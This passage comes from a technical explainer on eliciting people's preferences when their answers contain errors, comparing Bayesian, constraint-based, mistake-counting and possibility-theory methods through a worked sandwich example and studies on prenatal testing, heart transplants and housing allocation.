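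After the two conflicting answers, the software could ask "cheese or duck?" The person will say duck with probability 0.37, and the software would then recommend duck, with an expected utility of 7.42. Otherwise it would recommend cheese, with an expected utility of 7.60. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is 7.54, compared with 7.02 without asking, so the question is worth 0.51 points of utility.

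A common alternative is information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights, whether or not it affects the recommendation. Nadagouda and colleagues use a standard formula for it:

information gain = H(answer) − the average of H(answer | *w*).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the software's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that noise would still cause if the software had the person's exact weights.

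A yes/no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. If the person errs 10% of the time, the second term is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so no answer can provide more than about 0.53 bits. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely alternatives takes about 10 bits. That means at least 10 perfectly reliable answers, or an average of about 19 with a 10% error rate. Fewer are enough if some alternatives are much more likely than others to be the best. At an error rate of 20%, the limit falls to 0.28 bits.

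The two measures can disagree, as they do for the sandwiches after the two conflicting answers.

| Question | Expected value of information (points of utility) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese or duck? | 0.514 | 0.48 |
| Cheese or fish? | 0.513 | 0.49 |
| Fish or duck? | 0.511 | 0.47 |
| Duck or ham? | 0.509 | 0.46 |
| Fish or ham? | 0.462 | 0.42 |
| Cheese or ham? | 0.397 | 0.53 |

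"Cheese or ham?" provides the most information because it splits the probability almost in half, but it is the least useful question for choosing lunch, since those two sandwiches never differ by more than 2 points, while duck and cheese can differ by 9. Software that only has to make one recommendation should choose questions by their value of information. Information gain makes more sense when the goal is to learn the weights themselves, for example for use in many later decisions.

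Calculating the value of information for every possible question takes a long time when there are many alternatives. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for questions that ask a person to pick their favourite from a set. They consider the expected utility of selection, which is the average utility the person would get if they received whatever they picked. For cheese and duck, this is 7.93 with perfect answers, higher than for any other pair of sandwiches. They show that, under very general assumptions, the set with the highest expected utility of selection is both the best shortlist to recommend and the best question to ask.

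This makes the search easier because the software doesn't need to work out a new recommendation for every possible answer. An extra option also adds less value when the shortlist already contains good ones, so the software can build a good list by adding one option at a time. Viappiani and Boutilier also provide worst-case guarantees for noisy answers under a constant error rate and under a logit model, which extends the logistic model to choices among several options.

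With errors, the expected utility of selection for cheese and duck falls to 7.54, because the person receives the wrong sandwich 10% of the time. This equals the expected utility calculated above for that question, since the software would recommend whichever sandwich the person picked. The two measures differ for "duck or ham?", because after the answer "ham" the software would recommend cheese.

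### Questions that people can answer

With a constant error rate, the second term in the formula for information gain is the same for every question, so questions don't rank higher for being easy to answer. If people are instead modeled as making more mistakes on close choices, this term varies between questions, and their ranking can change completely.

Before the first sandwich question, for example, "cheese or ham?" provides 0.53 bits and "cheese or duck?" 0.49 if the error rate is a constant 10%. Under the logistic model with *β* = 1, "cheese or ham?" provides 0.19 bits and "cheese or duck?" 0.61, because many people would find cheese and ham too similar in value to answer reliably, while most have a clear preference between cheese and duck. A question is therefore most useful when the person can answer it easily and the software can't predict the answer.

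*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al., 2019) builds a method around this idea. As Nadagouda and colleagues describe it, the method's information criterion balances uncertainty about the answer against the person's ability to give one. The benefit depends on the noise model, because software that assumes a constant error rate will keep choosing hard questions and give the answers too much weight.

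### A prior learned from patients

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied the Bayesian loop to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can choose either of two tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome, or decline both. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage, and the earlier one is more accurate but riskier. At the time, doctors commonly recommended testing for every woman over 35, but Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how the woman felt about the possible outcomes.

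Chajewska and colleagues' model had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. They estimated a prior from the utility functions of 51 women who had considered prenatal testing. Each question asked whether the woman would prefer to have one outcome for certain or to take a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a stated probability of the best. That probability could be any number between 0 and 1, but they proved that the most valuable question always uses a probability at which two courses of action tie, so the software only had to compare a limited number of questions.

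They tested the method by repeatedly estimating the prior from four fifths of the women and simulating the elicitation for the rest. With a looser threshold for the expected loss, the method asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average actual loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. With a tighter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The questions were fairly easy, because the stated probability was on average 0.21 away from the value at which the woman would have been indifferent.

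These results show how much a good prior can help, but they don't show that the method can handle mistakes, because the simulated answers came directly from the women's recorded utility functions and contained none. A Bayesian method tolerates errors only if its noise model includes them, and this software treated each answer as certain. A wrong answer would have reduced the probability of the true utility function to zero, as a hard constraint does.

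### Looking more than one question ahead

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, added response errors and a penalty for each question. He also noted that the usual way of choosing questions, by their expected value of information, can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with others. This is because the value is normally calculated "myopically", as if the software will make its recommendation right after the next answer.

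Boutilier's example has six outcomes arranged in a circle. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person loves. The software can choose a safe option worth about 0.75, or one of six gambles that each give a 50% chance of either outcome in a neighbouring pair. The gamble on the pair the person loves is worth about 0.95.

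Suppose the software asks about one outcome and learns that the person loves it. Two pairs remain possible. Gambling on one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if the other one is. The average is 0.725, still below the safe option's 0.75. If the person dislikes the outcome, four pairs remain and gambling is even less attractive. No single answer can change the recommendation, so the myopic method gives every question a value of zero, asks nothing and picks the safe option. But two or three well-chosen questions would identify the right pair and raise the utility from 0.75 to 0.95. They would be well worth asking even though Boutilier deducts 0.02 of utility for each question.

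He therefore treated the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's utility function, and the actions are the questions and the final recommendation. A plan can include a question that becomes useful only after later ones.

Planning this far ahead is difficult. For a problem with just four outcomes and six possible decisions, Boutilier's computer needed more than three hours to prepare, but could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The plan was only approximate, and the software often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Most later methods discussed here look only one question ahead. The example shows that such a method shouldn't stop just because no single question seems valuable, since a large expected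 loss is a reason to continue.

### The cost of computation

Bayesian updating is easy for the sandwiches because the posterior consists of a few flat steps along a line. With more criteria, each answer divides a space of several dimensions, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly. In one of Boutilier's exact representations, it can double with every answer, so 20 answers could produce over a million pieces. Choosing a question requires further computation, since 1,000 alternatives form 499,500 pairs.

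A common solution is to replace the full distribution with a large random sample of possible weights. After each answer, the software multiplies the probability of each sampled set of weights by the likelihood of that answer under those weights, then averages over the sample. The Bayesian method that Escamocher and colleagues tested used 50,000 sampled sets of weights and built its questions step by step to obtain a high expected utility of selection. They note that a larger sample might improve accuracy but would add to the few seconds the method already took per question. That delay is a nuisance on a website but hardly a problem for someone making a medical decision.

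Another solution is to restrict the posterior to a simple shape. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, argue that a practical method must work in real time, handle several attributes, demand little mental effort, tolerate noise and cope with large problems. They adapted TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games. A formula updates the estimate of a person's preferences after each answer, just as TrueSkill updates a player's rating after each match, so the software doesn't need a large sample.

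Researchers have applied the Bayesian approach widely. In 2019, Sauré and Vielma used normal distributions to approximate the posterior in market research surveys. The most probable preferences then lie inside an ellipsoid, and standard optimisation software can search for a good question. The same year, Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard applied Bayesian updating to models such as ordered weighted averaging. Their method chooses questions that should reduce expected regret.

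Nadagouda and colleagues construct a good question directly instead of comparing all possible ones. Their method, Info-Synth, creates two options on opposite sides of the current estimate of the person's ideal option, so that both answers are equally likely. The options differ along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain. They are a moderate distance apart because the method's noise model treats answers about such pairs as the most reliable. If the options have to come from an existing list, the software evaluates only pairs that resemble the constructed one.

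In simulations, Info-Synth estimated preferences more accurately than an earlier method for constructing questions when there was a lot of noise, and the two performed about equally well when there was little. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method was not designed for their noise model, which makes the comparison less informative. On summaries of Reddit posts, their approach predicted preferences about as well as a search through all pairs and took much less time, but that test used the preferences of only one randomly selected person.

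### Stopping rules and adaptive questions

Choosing questions based on earlier answers can invalidate ordinary statistical tests, because the usual formulas for an estimate's accuracy assume that the questions were fixed in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look favorable will also find spurious effects too often.

Bayesian probabilities don't have this problem, as Calvo Pascual and Mazurek explain. The software chooses each question using only the earlier questions and answers, which it has already taken into account. Given the person's true preferences, an answer is equally probable whether the question was planned in advance or chosen a moment ago, so the likelihood and the posterior don't change. The decision to stop doesn't change them either.

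Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use this to put an upper limit on the probability that the current leader is not the best alternative, by adding up the posterior probabilities that each rival is better than the leader. The sum is never below the true probability, but it can be far above it when several rivals would beat the leader in the same circumstances. After the three sandwich answers, duck has a 21% chance of not being the best. The chances that ham, fish and cheese are better than duck are 21%, 20% and 19%, which add up to 59%. Software that relied on the sum would ask more questions than necessary.

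It can also take many questions to determine which of two almost equally good alternatives is better. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore let the user accept a small loss. In their simulations, the software stopped when the upper bound on the probability of losing more than 5% fell to 10%. This avoided 11% to 36% of the additional questions it could have asked. The loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of the runs that stopped for this reason, which is within the intended 10%.

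The rule remains valid under adaptive questioning, but only as a statement about the posterior. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek point out that its actual error rate depends on how well the prior matches the people and the noise. If the assumed noise is too low, the software will stop too early even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

### How much the prior matters

The choice of prior can change the recommendation when there are few answers. Suppose most previous customers cared mainly about price. The software could then use a prior that is highest at a flavour weight of 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at a weight of 1. After the same three answers as before, the average flavour weight is 0.53 instead of 0.75, and the software recommends ham instead of duck. If the person says "duck over ham" once more, the average rises to 0.74 and the software recommends duck, so the unsuitable prior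 adds one question here.

The prior's effect doesn't always fade. If the prior gives zero probability to flavour weights above 0.7, no number of answers can make duck the recommendation, because multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero. A prior should therefore give some probability to every set of weights a person could have.

With three or more criteria, there are several ways to define a "uniform" prior over the weights. One is to make every set of weights that sums to one equally probable. Another is to draw each weight at random between 0 and 1 and then divide them all by their total. Escamocher and colleagues note that the second method favours nearly equal weights. It therefore gives a low initial probability to the preferences of someone who cares about only one criterion. They see the need for any prior as a drawback of Bayesian methods, and their own method only counts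 mistakes.

Data from other people can improve the prior. Chajewska and colleagues used this approach, but with only 51 women they had to assume that a woman's feelings about one outcome were unrelated to her feelings about another. In *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Guo and Sanner learn a prior from previous users, taking into account the characteristics of both users and items. The software can then ask a new user fewer questions because it has already learned about similar people.

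A prior learned from earlier users saves the most time for people who resemble them. It gives unusual preferences a low probability, so someone who holds them has to answer more questions before the software infers those preferences correctly. The software may also stop asking too early, because it calculates the expected loss from the same prior and so underestimates it.

### Guarantees that hold on average

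An expected loss of 0.22 is the average loss over many people who gave the same answers, if their weights followed the prior and their mistakes followed the noise model. One person's loss can be much larger. After the first mistaken answer in the sandwich example, the person with a flavour weight of 0.9 would lose 3.6, about 16 times the expected loss.

The prenatal study shows the same gap without response errors. With the looser threshold, the average loss was at most 0.04, but one simulated woman lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. The tighter threshold reduced the largest loss to 0.087. For a medical decision, the number of people who suffer a large loss may matter more than the average loss. In that case, a better stopping rule would limit the probability of a large loss, as Calvo Pascual and Mazurek do.

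Minimax regret doesn't close this gap, because its limit on the loss fails once an answer is wrong. A guarantee for each individual requires a stronger assumption about errors. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) assume that people answer wrongly only when two options differ in utility by no more than a fixed margin. Their method, which isn't Bayesian, narrows down the possible weights as hard constraints do, but allows for this margin. The assumption covers hesitation over close choices but not careless answers to easy questions. With a margin of 1 point, the method would still exclude the true weight of the person in the sandwich example who says "fish over duck", because they actually prefer duck by 1.4 points.

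Zilberstein and colleagues asked people what they wanted a heart transplant system to achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery, instead of asking which patient should receive a heart. Their method needed about 40 questions per participant, and in noisy simulations its error was 30% lower than that of a recent competitor that needs about as many.

Participants could also explain their answers in their own words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave the answers and explanations to large language models and asked them to predict people's choices. None of the models was more accurate than a simple weighted sum. This matters for using language models as interviewers, since free explanations are the main extra evidence such an interviewer could collect. However, the experiment tested only prediction, and a model might still be useful for wording questions or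 noticing that someone has misunderstood one.

Zilberstein and colleagues then combined the participants' weights and searched for the allocation policy that served them best. Their policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But they measured both policies with the utility function they had used to design the new one. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether the participants' answers, including any mistakes, represented what they wanted.

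## Constraint methods that allow for some wrong answers

Bayesian methods tolerate wrong answers, but they need a prior and often a lot of computation. Set-based methods can also tolerate errors if they loosen their constraints. To compare ways of loosening them, suppose the person with a flavour weight of 0.9 answers all six sandwich questions once, saying "fish over duck" by mistake but answering the other five correctly. No flavour weight fits all six answers, so hard constraints would leave the feasible set empty.

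### Slack variables

A slack variable measures how badly a set of weights violates an answer. If the person's answer number *k* is that they prefer *xₖ* to *yₖ*, the hard constraint *u*(*xₖ*) ≥ *u*(*yₖ*) becomes

*u*(*xₖ*) − *u*(*yₖ*) ≥ −*εₖ*, with *εₖ* ≥ 0.

The software then looks for the weights that need the least total slack. For the six answers, this is a flavour weight of 0.7, which violates "fish over duck" and "fish over ham" by 0.2 points each. Duck and ham tie at that weight, so the software can't choose between them. The true weight of 0.9 violates only one answer, but by 1.4 points, so it appears to fit worse.

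Maximum-margin methods also use slack, but they want the preferred alternative to win by a clear margin *μ*. They look for the weights that maximise

*μ* − *C*(*ε*₁ + … + *ε_K*), subject to *u*(*xₖ*) − *u*(*yₖ*) ≥ *μ* − *εₖ* for every answer.

*C* is the penalty for each point of slack. Someone has to choose its value, and the choice can change the recommendation. For the six answers, *C* = 1/2 gives a best flavour weight of about 0.69 and the software recommends ham, while *C* = 1/3 gives a best flavour weight of 1 and it recommends duck. When *C* = 1/2, the software maximises the average of the two smallest differences *u*(*xₖ*) − *u*(*yₖ*), so the one wrong answer has a strong influence. When *C* = 1/3, it maximises the average of the three smallest, so that answer has less influence.

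Teso, Passerini and Viappiani proposed an interactive maximum-margin method in 2016. Escamocher and colleagues consider it resistant to noise but note that it was designed for configuration problems, where the software assembles an option from parts instead of choosing one from a list.

CLEO, a program by Campigotto and colleagues, represents a person's wishes as weighted logical conditions, for example that a flight should have fewer than two stopovers. It recommends the configuration whose satisfied conditions have the highest total weight. After each comparison, it refits the weights, allowing them to contradict some answers. It also favours setting most weights to zero, because people care about only a few of the many possible conditions. Campigotto and colleagues report that CLEO coped with inaccurate answers and recovered from poor initial choices.

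The penalty for slack is easy to adjust, but the result is a single best-fitting set of weights. Unlike a feasible set, it provides no limit on how much the person could lose.

### A limit on the number of wrong answers

Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) kept the feasible set but allowed a certain number of answers to be wrong. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, describe how this works. Each answer gets a variable *zₖ*, which is 1 if the software treats the answer as wrong and 0 otherwise. The constraints are then

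*u*(*xₖ*) − *u*(*yₖ*) ≥ −*Mzₖ* and *z*₁ + … + *z_K* ≤ *B*.

*M* is a number so large that the constraint has no effect when *zₖ* is 1, and *B* is the number of wrong answers allowed. The table below shows how many of the six answers each flavour weight violates.

| Flavour weight | Answers violated | Best sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 5 | Cheese |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 4 | Ham |
| 0.625 to 0.643 | 3 | Ham |
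| 0.643 to 0.667 | 2 | Ham |
| 0.667 to 0.7 | 3 | Ham |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 2 | Duck |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | Duck |

If the software allows one wrong answer, only weights of 0.75 or more remain, and duck is best at all of them. If it allows two, the feasible set has two separate pieces, and ham is the best sandwich in one of them. Minimax regret still recommends duck, but with a maximum regret of 0.57 instead of zero. Bertsimas and O'Hair instead choose the alternative with the highest worst-case utility, which would be ham, because ham is worth 7 at every weight, while duck could be worth as little as 6.4.

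The true weights stay in the feasible set as long as the person makes no more than *B* mistakes. With six answers and a 10% error rate, the chance of this is 53% with hard constraints (*B* = 0), 89% with *B* = 1 and 98% with *B* = 2. With 20 answers, *B* has to be 4 to reach 96%. Raising *B* therefore makes the guarantee more likely to hold but weaker, because more weights remain feasible.

Allowing for wrong answers also makes the computation harder. There are 6,196 ways to choose up to four wrong answers out of 20, and each leaves a different set of weights. Integer programming, a standard technique for problems with yes/no variables, can search these combinations without listing them all.

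### A limit on the total size of the errors

Vayanos and colleagues object that a limit on the number of mistakes allows for very unlikely ones. Someone who loves duck could say they prefer cheese, and that would count the same as a slip on a close question. They limit the total slack instead:

*ε*₁ + … + *ε_K* ≤ Γ.

They call Γ the budget of uncertainty. To choose it, they assume that the person misjudges each alternative's utility by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation *σ*. They then set

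Γ = 2*σ*√*K* × erf⁻¹(2*p* − 1),

where *p* is the desired probability that the budget will be large enough and erf⁻¹ is a standard function for converting probabilities into distances on a normal curve. For six questions, a *σ* of 0.5 points and a *p* of 90%, the budget is 2.2 points. The table shows what different budgets would do with the six sandwich answers, using minimax regret.

| Budget (points) | Feasible flavour weights | Recommendation | Reported maximum regret |
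|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | None | None |
| 0.5 | 0.69 to 0.75 | Duck | 0.13 |
| 1.4 | 0.63 to 0.90 | Duck | 0.71 |
| 2.2 | 0.61 to 1 | Duck | 0.94 |

The budget has to be at least 1.4 to keep the true weight of 0.9 in the feasible set, because the answer "fish over duck" is wrong by that much. A budget of 0.5 happens to produce the right recommendation, but it excludes the true weight, so the reported regret of 0.13 is not a valid limit.

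This approach always keeps the feasible set in one piece, so the software can calculate regret with ordinary linear programming. Like the fixed margin that Zilberstein and colleagues allow, it handles hesitation over close questions better than careless answers to easy ones. For example, "cheese over duck" would be wrong by 3.6 points, more than any budget in the table.

The formula for Γ also gives too small a budget for long questionnaires. Slack can't be negative, so errors only add up, and their total tends to grow in proportion to the number of questions. The budget grows only with the square root of that number, as if errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. This should matter little for the surveys of about ten questions that Vayanos and colleagues have in mind.

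### Mixtures of polyhedra

Software can also keep several feasible sets at once, each based on a different assumption about which answers to trust. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) did this with a probability distribution over a mixture of polyhedra. A polyhedron is the region that satisfies a set of linear constraints, so in the sandwich example it is an interval.

A constant error rate can be treated as such a mixture. Someone with an error rate of 10% behaves like a person who answers correctly 80% of the time and tosses a coin the other 20%. Each answer is therefore either reliable or random, so the two conflicting answers "fish over duck" and "duck over ham" give four possibilities. The probabilities assume that all flavour weights were equally likely at the start.

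| Reliable answers | Feasible flavour weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 0% |
| Only "fish over duck" | 0 to 0.667 | 61% |
| Only "duck over ham" | 0.7 to 1 | 27% |
| Neither | 0 to 1 | 11% |

The flavour weight is at least 0.7 in all of the third case and in 30% of the fourth, which gives a total probability of 31%. Bayes' rule gave the same result for these answers because, in this example, the mixture is another way to write the Bayesian posterior. It therefore depends on the same assumptions about the prior and the error rate.

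The number of pieces can double with every answer, as it can in some exact Bayesian methods. Vayanos and colleagues give this growth as a reason to prefer a single polyhedron with an error budget.

### Tests of the error budget

Vayanos and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on randomly generated alternatives and simulated people. The table gives average results after ten questions, each of which the software chose based on the earlier answers. Guaranteed utility is the worst-case utility of the recommendation, scaled so that 0 is the result with no questions and 1 is the result with full knowledge of the person's preferences. A true rank of 1 means the software found the person's favourite.

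| Method | Guaranteed utility | True rank |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of errors (Vayanos and colleagues) | 0.94 | 4.32 |
| Limit on the number of errors (Bertsimas and O'Hair) | 0.59 | 7.82 |
| Mixture of polyhedra (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia) | 0.66 | 5.73 |
| Bayesian ellipsoids (Sauré and Vielma) | 0.73 | 4.00 |
| Random questions | 0.70 | 7.05 |

The new method chooses its questions to maximise guaranteed utility, so its lead on that measure is expected. True rank is a fairer measure. The new method had a better true rank on average over questionnaires of one to ten questions (6.4 against 7.6 for the Bayesian method), but the Bayesian method was slightly better after ten questions. The new method therefore seems most useful when people will answer only a few questions.

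Vayanos and colleagues then applied the error budget, together with minimax regret, to policies for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. A policy that keeps the most people housed may not be the fairest. The researchers had discussed the problem with the agency responsible in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people are homeless on any given night.

The study used real housing records for 22,165 single adults in 16 local homelessness programmes, including the help each person received and whether they were still housed a year later. The researchers generated 25 hypothetical policies, each a small decision tree that assigns housing based on a person's answers to a standard survey. They described each policy by 17 attributes: one for effectiveness, two for how easy it is to understand, and 14 for fairness across race, age and gender. They used the records to estimate how well each policy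 would have worked.

Vayanos and colleagues tested the software on 50 simulated officials, each with randomly drawn weights. In the main tests, the errors in the officials' answers had a standard deviation of 0 or 0.025. After seven adaptive questions, the software always recommended the best policy when there were no errors, and one of the best six when there were. The researchers planned to question real policy-makers later.

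Allowing for larger errors made the guarantee much weaker. On a scale where its value before any questions is 1, worst-case regret after ten adaptive questions was 0.23 if the software assumed no errors, 0.49 if it assumed errors with a standard deviation of 0.025, and 0.57 if it assumed a standard deviation of 0.05.

Vayanos and colleagues also tested their method with the wrong assumed standard deviation. When the software chose all its questions in advance, worst-case regret worsened by 0.03 on average and the true rank of the worst recommendation by 2.4 places. With adaptive questions, regret was practically unchanged and the rank worsened by half a place. They conclude that the method is quite robust to this mistake.

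But the assumed value was only ever wrong by 0.005, for example 0.025 when the truth was 0.020 or 0.030, so the test doesn't show what would happen if people made errors twice as large as expected. Worst-case regret is also a poor warning sign of a wrong assumption, because the software calculates it from the assumed error size. When the software assumed perfect answers but the true standard deviation was 0.005, worst-case regret after seven adaptive questions stayed at 0.264, even though the worst recommendation fell from first place to third.

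### Counting mistakes

All of these limits require someone to decide in advance how much error to allow. Escamocher and colleagues avoid this by comparing sets of weights with one another. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a few thousand sets of weights at random. Most of the experiments used 4,000.
2. After each answer, count how many of the answers so far would be mistakes if a given set of weights were the true one.
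3. Keep every set of weights whose count is within *κ* of the lowest count. The experiments used *κ* = 2.
4. Ask the person to compare two alternatives that are each the favourite under some of the remaining weights.
5. Stop when all the remaining weights have the same favourite, and recommend it.

The method never permanently discards the sampled weights, so those that conflicted with an early answer can return if later answers show that it was probably wrong. Sampling also avoids a difficult calculation, because the weights with the fewest mistakes can form many separate regions, as the weights within the two-mistake limit did in the sandwich example.

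In the fourth step, the faster version of the algorithm starts with the weights that have the fewest mistakes. If these weights rank different alternatives first, it asks about the two most often ranked first. If they all rank the same alternative first, it compares that alternative with the other one most often ranked first by weights with one more mistake, and then by those with two more.

With the six sandwich answers, the lowest count is one mistake, for flavour weights of 0.75 and above, which favour duck. Weights with up to three mistakes also remain, and some of them favour ham, so the software asks "duck or ham?" again. If the person correctly says duck twice, every weight that favours ham has at least four mistakes, and the software recommends duck after eight answers in total. It would have needed only seven answers with *κ* = 1, and six with *κ* = 0.

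### Why wrong weights fall behind

Consider the true weights and one wrong set of weights. If both imply the same answer to a question, the person's reply affects both counts equally, so only questions on which they differ can separate them. If the person answers such a question correctly, the wrong weights gain a mistake. If the person answers incorrectly, the true weights gain one. With an error rate of *ρ*, the lead of the true weights therefore changes on average by

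(1 − *ρ*) × 1 + *ρ* × (−1) = 1 − 2*ρ*

for each distinguishing question. After *n* of them, the average lead is *n*(1 − 2*ρ*), with a standard deviation of 2√(*nρ*(1 − *ρ*)). The lead grows in proportion to *n* but its random variation only with the square root of *n*, so the true weights eventually pull ahead whenever the error rate is below 50%.

At an error rate of 10%, the average lead after ten distinguishing questions is 8, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Wrong weights stay within two mistakes of the true ones only if the lead is 2 or less, which is more than three standard deviations below average.

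The software may stop before the lead has grown that large, however. Suppose only two candidates are left and it stops as soon as one is more than *κ* mistakes ahead. A standard result about random walks gives the probability that the wrong one wins:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)^(*κ*+1)).

| Error rate | Average gain per distinguishing question | Chance that the wrong candidate wins with *κ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
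| 10% | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 23% |

Counting mistakes doesn't require the error rate, but the right value of *κ* depends on it. A lead of three mistakes is much stronger evidence when people rarely err than when they err often.

### Accuracy and guarantees

Escamocher and colleagues tested how accuracy changes with the error rate, using 1,000 alternatives, four criteria and 10,000 sampled sets of weights. The algorithm found the simulated person's favourite in all 100 runs at each of the lower error rates. At the two highest rates, apparently 20% and 25%, it did so in 94% and 88% of runs. These failure rates are higher than those in the table above because the true weights have to beat many rivals instead of one. The researchers recommend a larger *κ* when people make many mistakes, which requires more questions.

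The number of sampled sets of weights also affects accuracy, because the algorithm can recommend an alternative only if it is best for at least one sampled set. With five criteria and a 10% error rate, increasing the number of sets from 2,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy from 97% to 100%, but it also raised the average number of questions from 27 to 34.5.

Escamocher and colleagues also prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as *κ* increases. With *N* sampled sets of weights, their proof limits this probability to

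*Nλ*^(*κ*+1) / (1 − *λ*), where *λ* = exp(−2(1/2 − *ρ*)²).

This limit is very loose. With 4,000 sets of weights and an error rate of 10%, *κ* would have to be 39 to bring it below 5%. The random-walk argument gives a tighter limit of *N*(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*))^(*κ*+1), which falls below 1% at *κ* = 5. At *κ* = 2, both formulas give values above 1 and so guarantee nothing, and the evidence that this setting works comes entirely from simulations.

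The proof also assumes that one of the sampled sets of weights would lead to the same answer as the true weights on every possible question. Escamocher and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they expect a large sample to contain something close. Errors must also be independent, and their probability must stay below some fixed value under 50%. The error rate can differ between questions, so the proof covers people who make more mistakes on close choices. It doesn't cover someone who has misread the menu and keeps giving the same wrong answer.

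The proof that the algorithm eventually finishes also requires it to keep returning to every question until it stops. A wrong set of weights may differ from the true one on only one question, and the algorithm can tell them apart only by asking that question repeatedly. The version tested doesn't keep returning to every question, but Escamocher and colleagues point out that it could occasionally go through them all.

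As with Bayesian methods, the questioning can take very long when alternatives are almost equal. If the person gets "fish or ham?" wrong 35% of the time, each repetition increases the true weights' lead by only 0.3 on average, and this gain approaches zero as the error rate approaches 50%. Escamocher and colleagues suggest stopping once the maximum regret over the remaining weights is below a small threshold.

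## Possibility theory and degrees of certainty

Counting mistakes gives every answer the same weight, although people are often surer of some answers than others. Adam and Destercke therefore attach a degree of certainty to each answer. Their method uses possibility theory, which developed from Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets in the 1970s. They wanted to keep the guarantees of minimax regret for people who answer correctly, and to let the software recover when someone makes a mistake.

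### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory gives each set of weights a grade from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). Unlike probabilities, these grades don't have to add up to one, so raising the grade of one set doesn't require lowering the others, and any number of sets can have grade 1. Before the first question, every flavour weight has grade 1, which expresses complete ignorance.

Two numbers then describe how far the software should believe a statement *A*, such as "this person likes fish better than duck":

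Π(*A*) = the highest grade of any weights at which *A* is true

N(*A*) = 1 − Π(not *A*)

Π is the possibility of the statement and N is its necessity. Suppose flavour weights up to 2/3 have grade 1 and higher ones have grade 0.3. "Fish is better than duck" then has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.7, while the opposite statement has a possibility of 0.3 and a necessity of 0. As long as some weights have grade 1, possibility and necessity can serve as upper and lower bounds on an unknown probability. In this example, the probability that the person prefers fish is between 0.7 and 1. Under complete ignorance, the bounds are 0 and 1.

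### Answers with a degree of certainty

If a person says they prefer *x* to *y* with certainty *α*, the weights that agree with the answer keep grade 1 and all others get grade 1 − *α*. An answer given with certainty 1 is a hard constraint. A certainty of 0 adds no information, and Adam (2024), in a summary of his PhD thesis "Learning Preferences under Severe Uncertainty", reserves it for people who can't compare the two alternatives.

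The person can state *α* as a number or choose it from a verbal scale, or an analyst can set the same value for every answer. In *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l'inférence*, Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025) interpret *α* as a price. Someone with a certainty of 0.7 would pay at most 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if their answer is true.

To combine several answers, the software takes either the minimum or the product of the grades each set of weights has received. The table shows the result when the person says "fish over duck" with certainty 0.7 and "duck over ham" with certainty 0.9.

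| Flavour weight | Grade from "fish over duck" | Grade from "duck over ham" | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2/3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No flavour weight now has grade 1, because none is consistent with both answers. The highest grade is 0.3, and Adam and Destercke measure the inconsistency as the difference between that and 1, which is 0.7. The true weight of 0.9 is among the most plausible.

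This works because the person was less certain of the wrong answer. If they had given the wrong answer with certainty 0.9 and the correct one with 0.7, weights up to 2/3 would have grade 0.3 and the true weight only 0.1. The method therefore depends on people being less sure when they are wrong, or on later answers correcting the mistake.

### Minimum or product

Repetition affects the two rules differently. If the person has misread the menu and says "fish over duck" twice with certainty 0.7, the minimum leaves the possibility of the true weight at 0.3, whereas the product, which treats the answers as independent, lowers it to 0.09. The minimum is safer when the same mistake is repeated, but it also ignores genuine confirmation.

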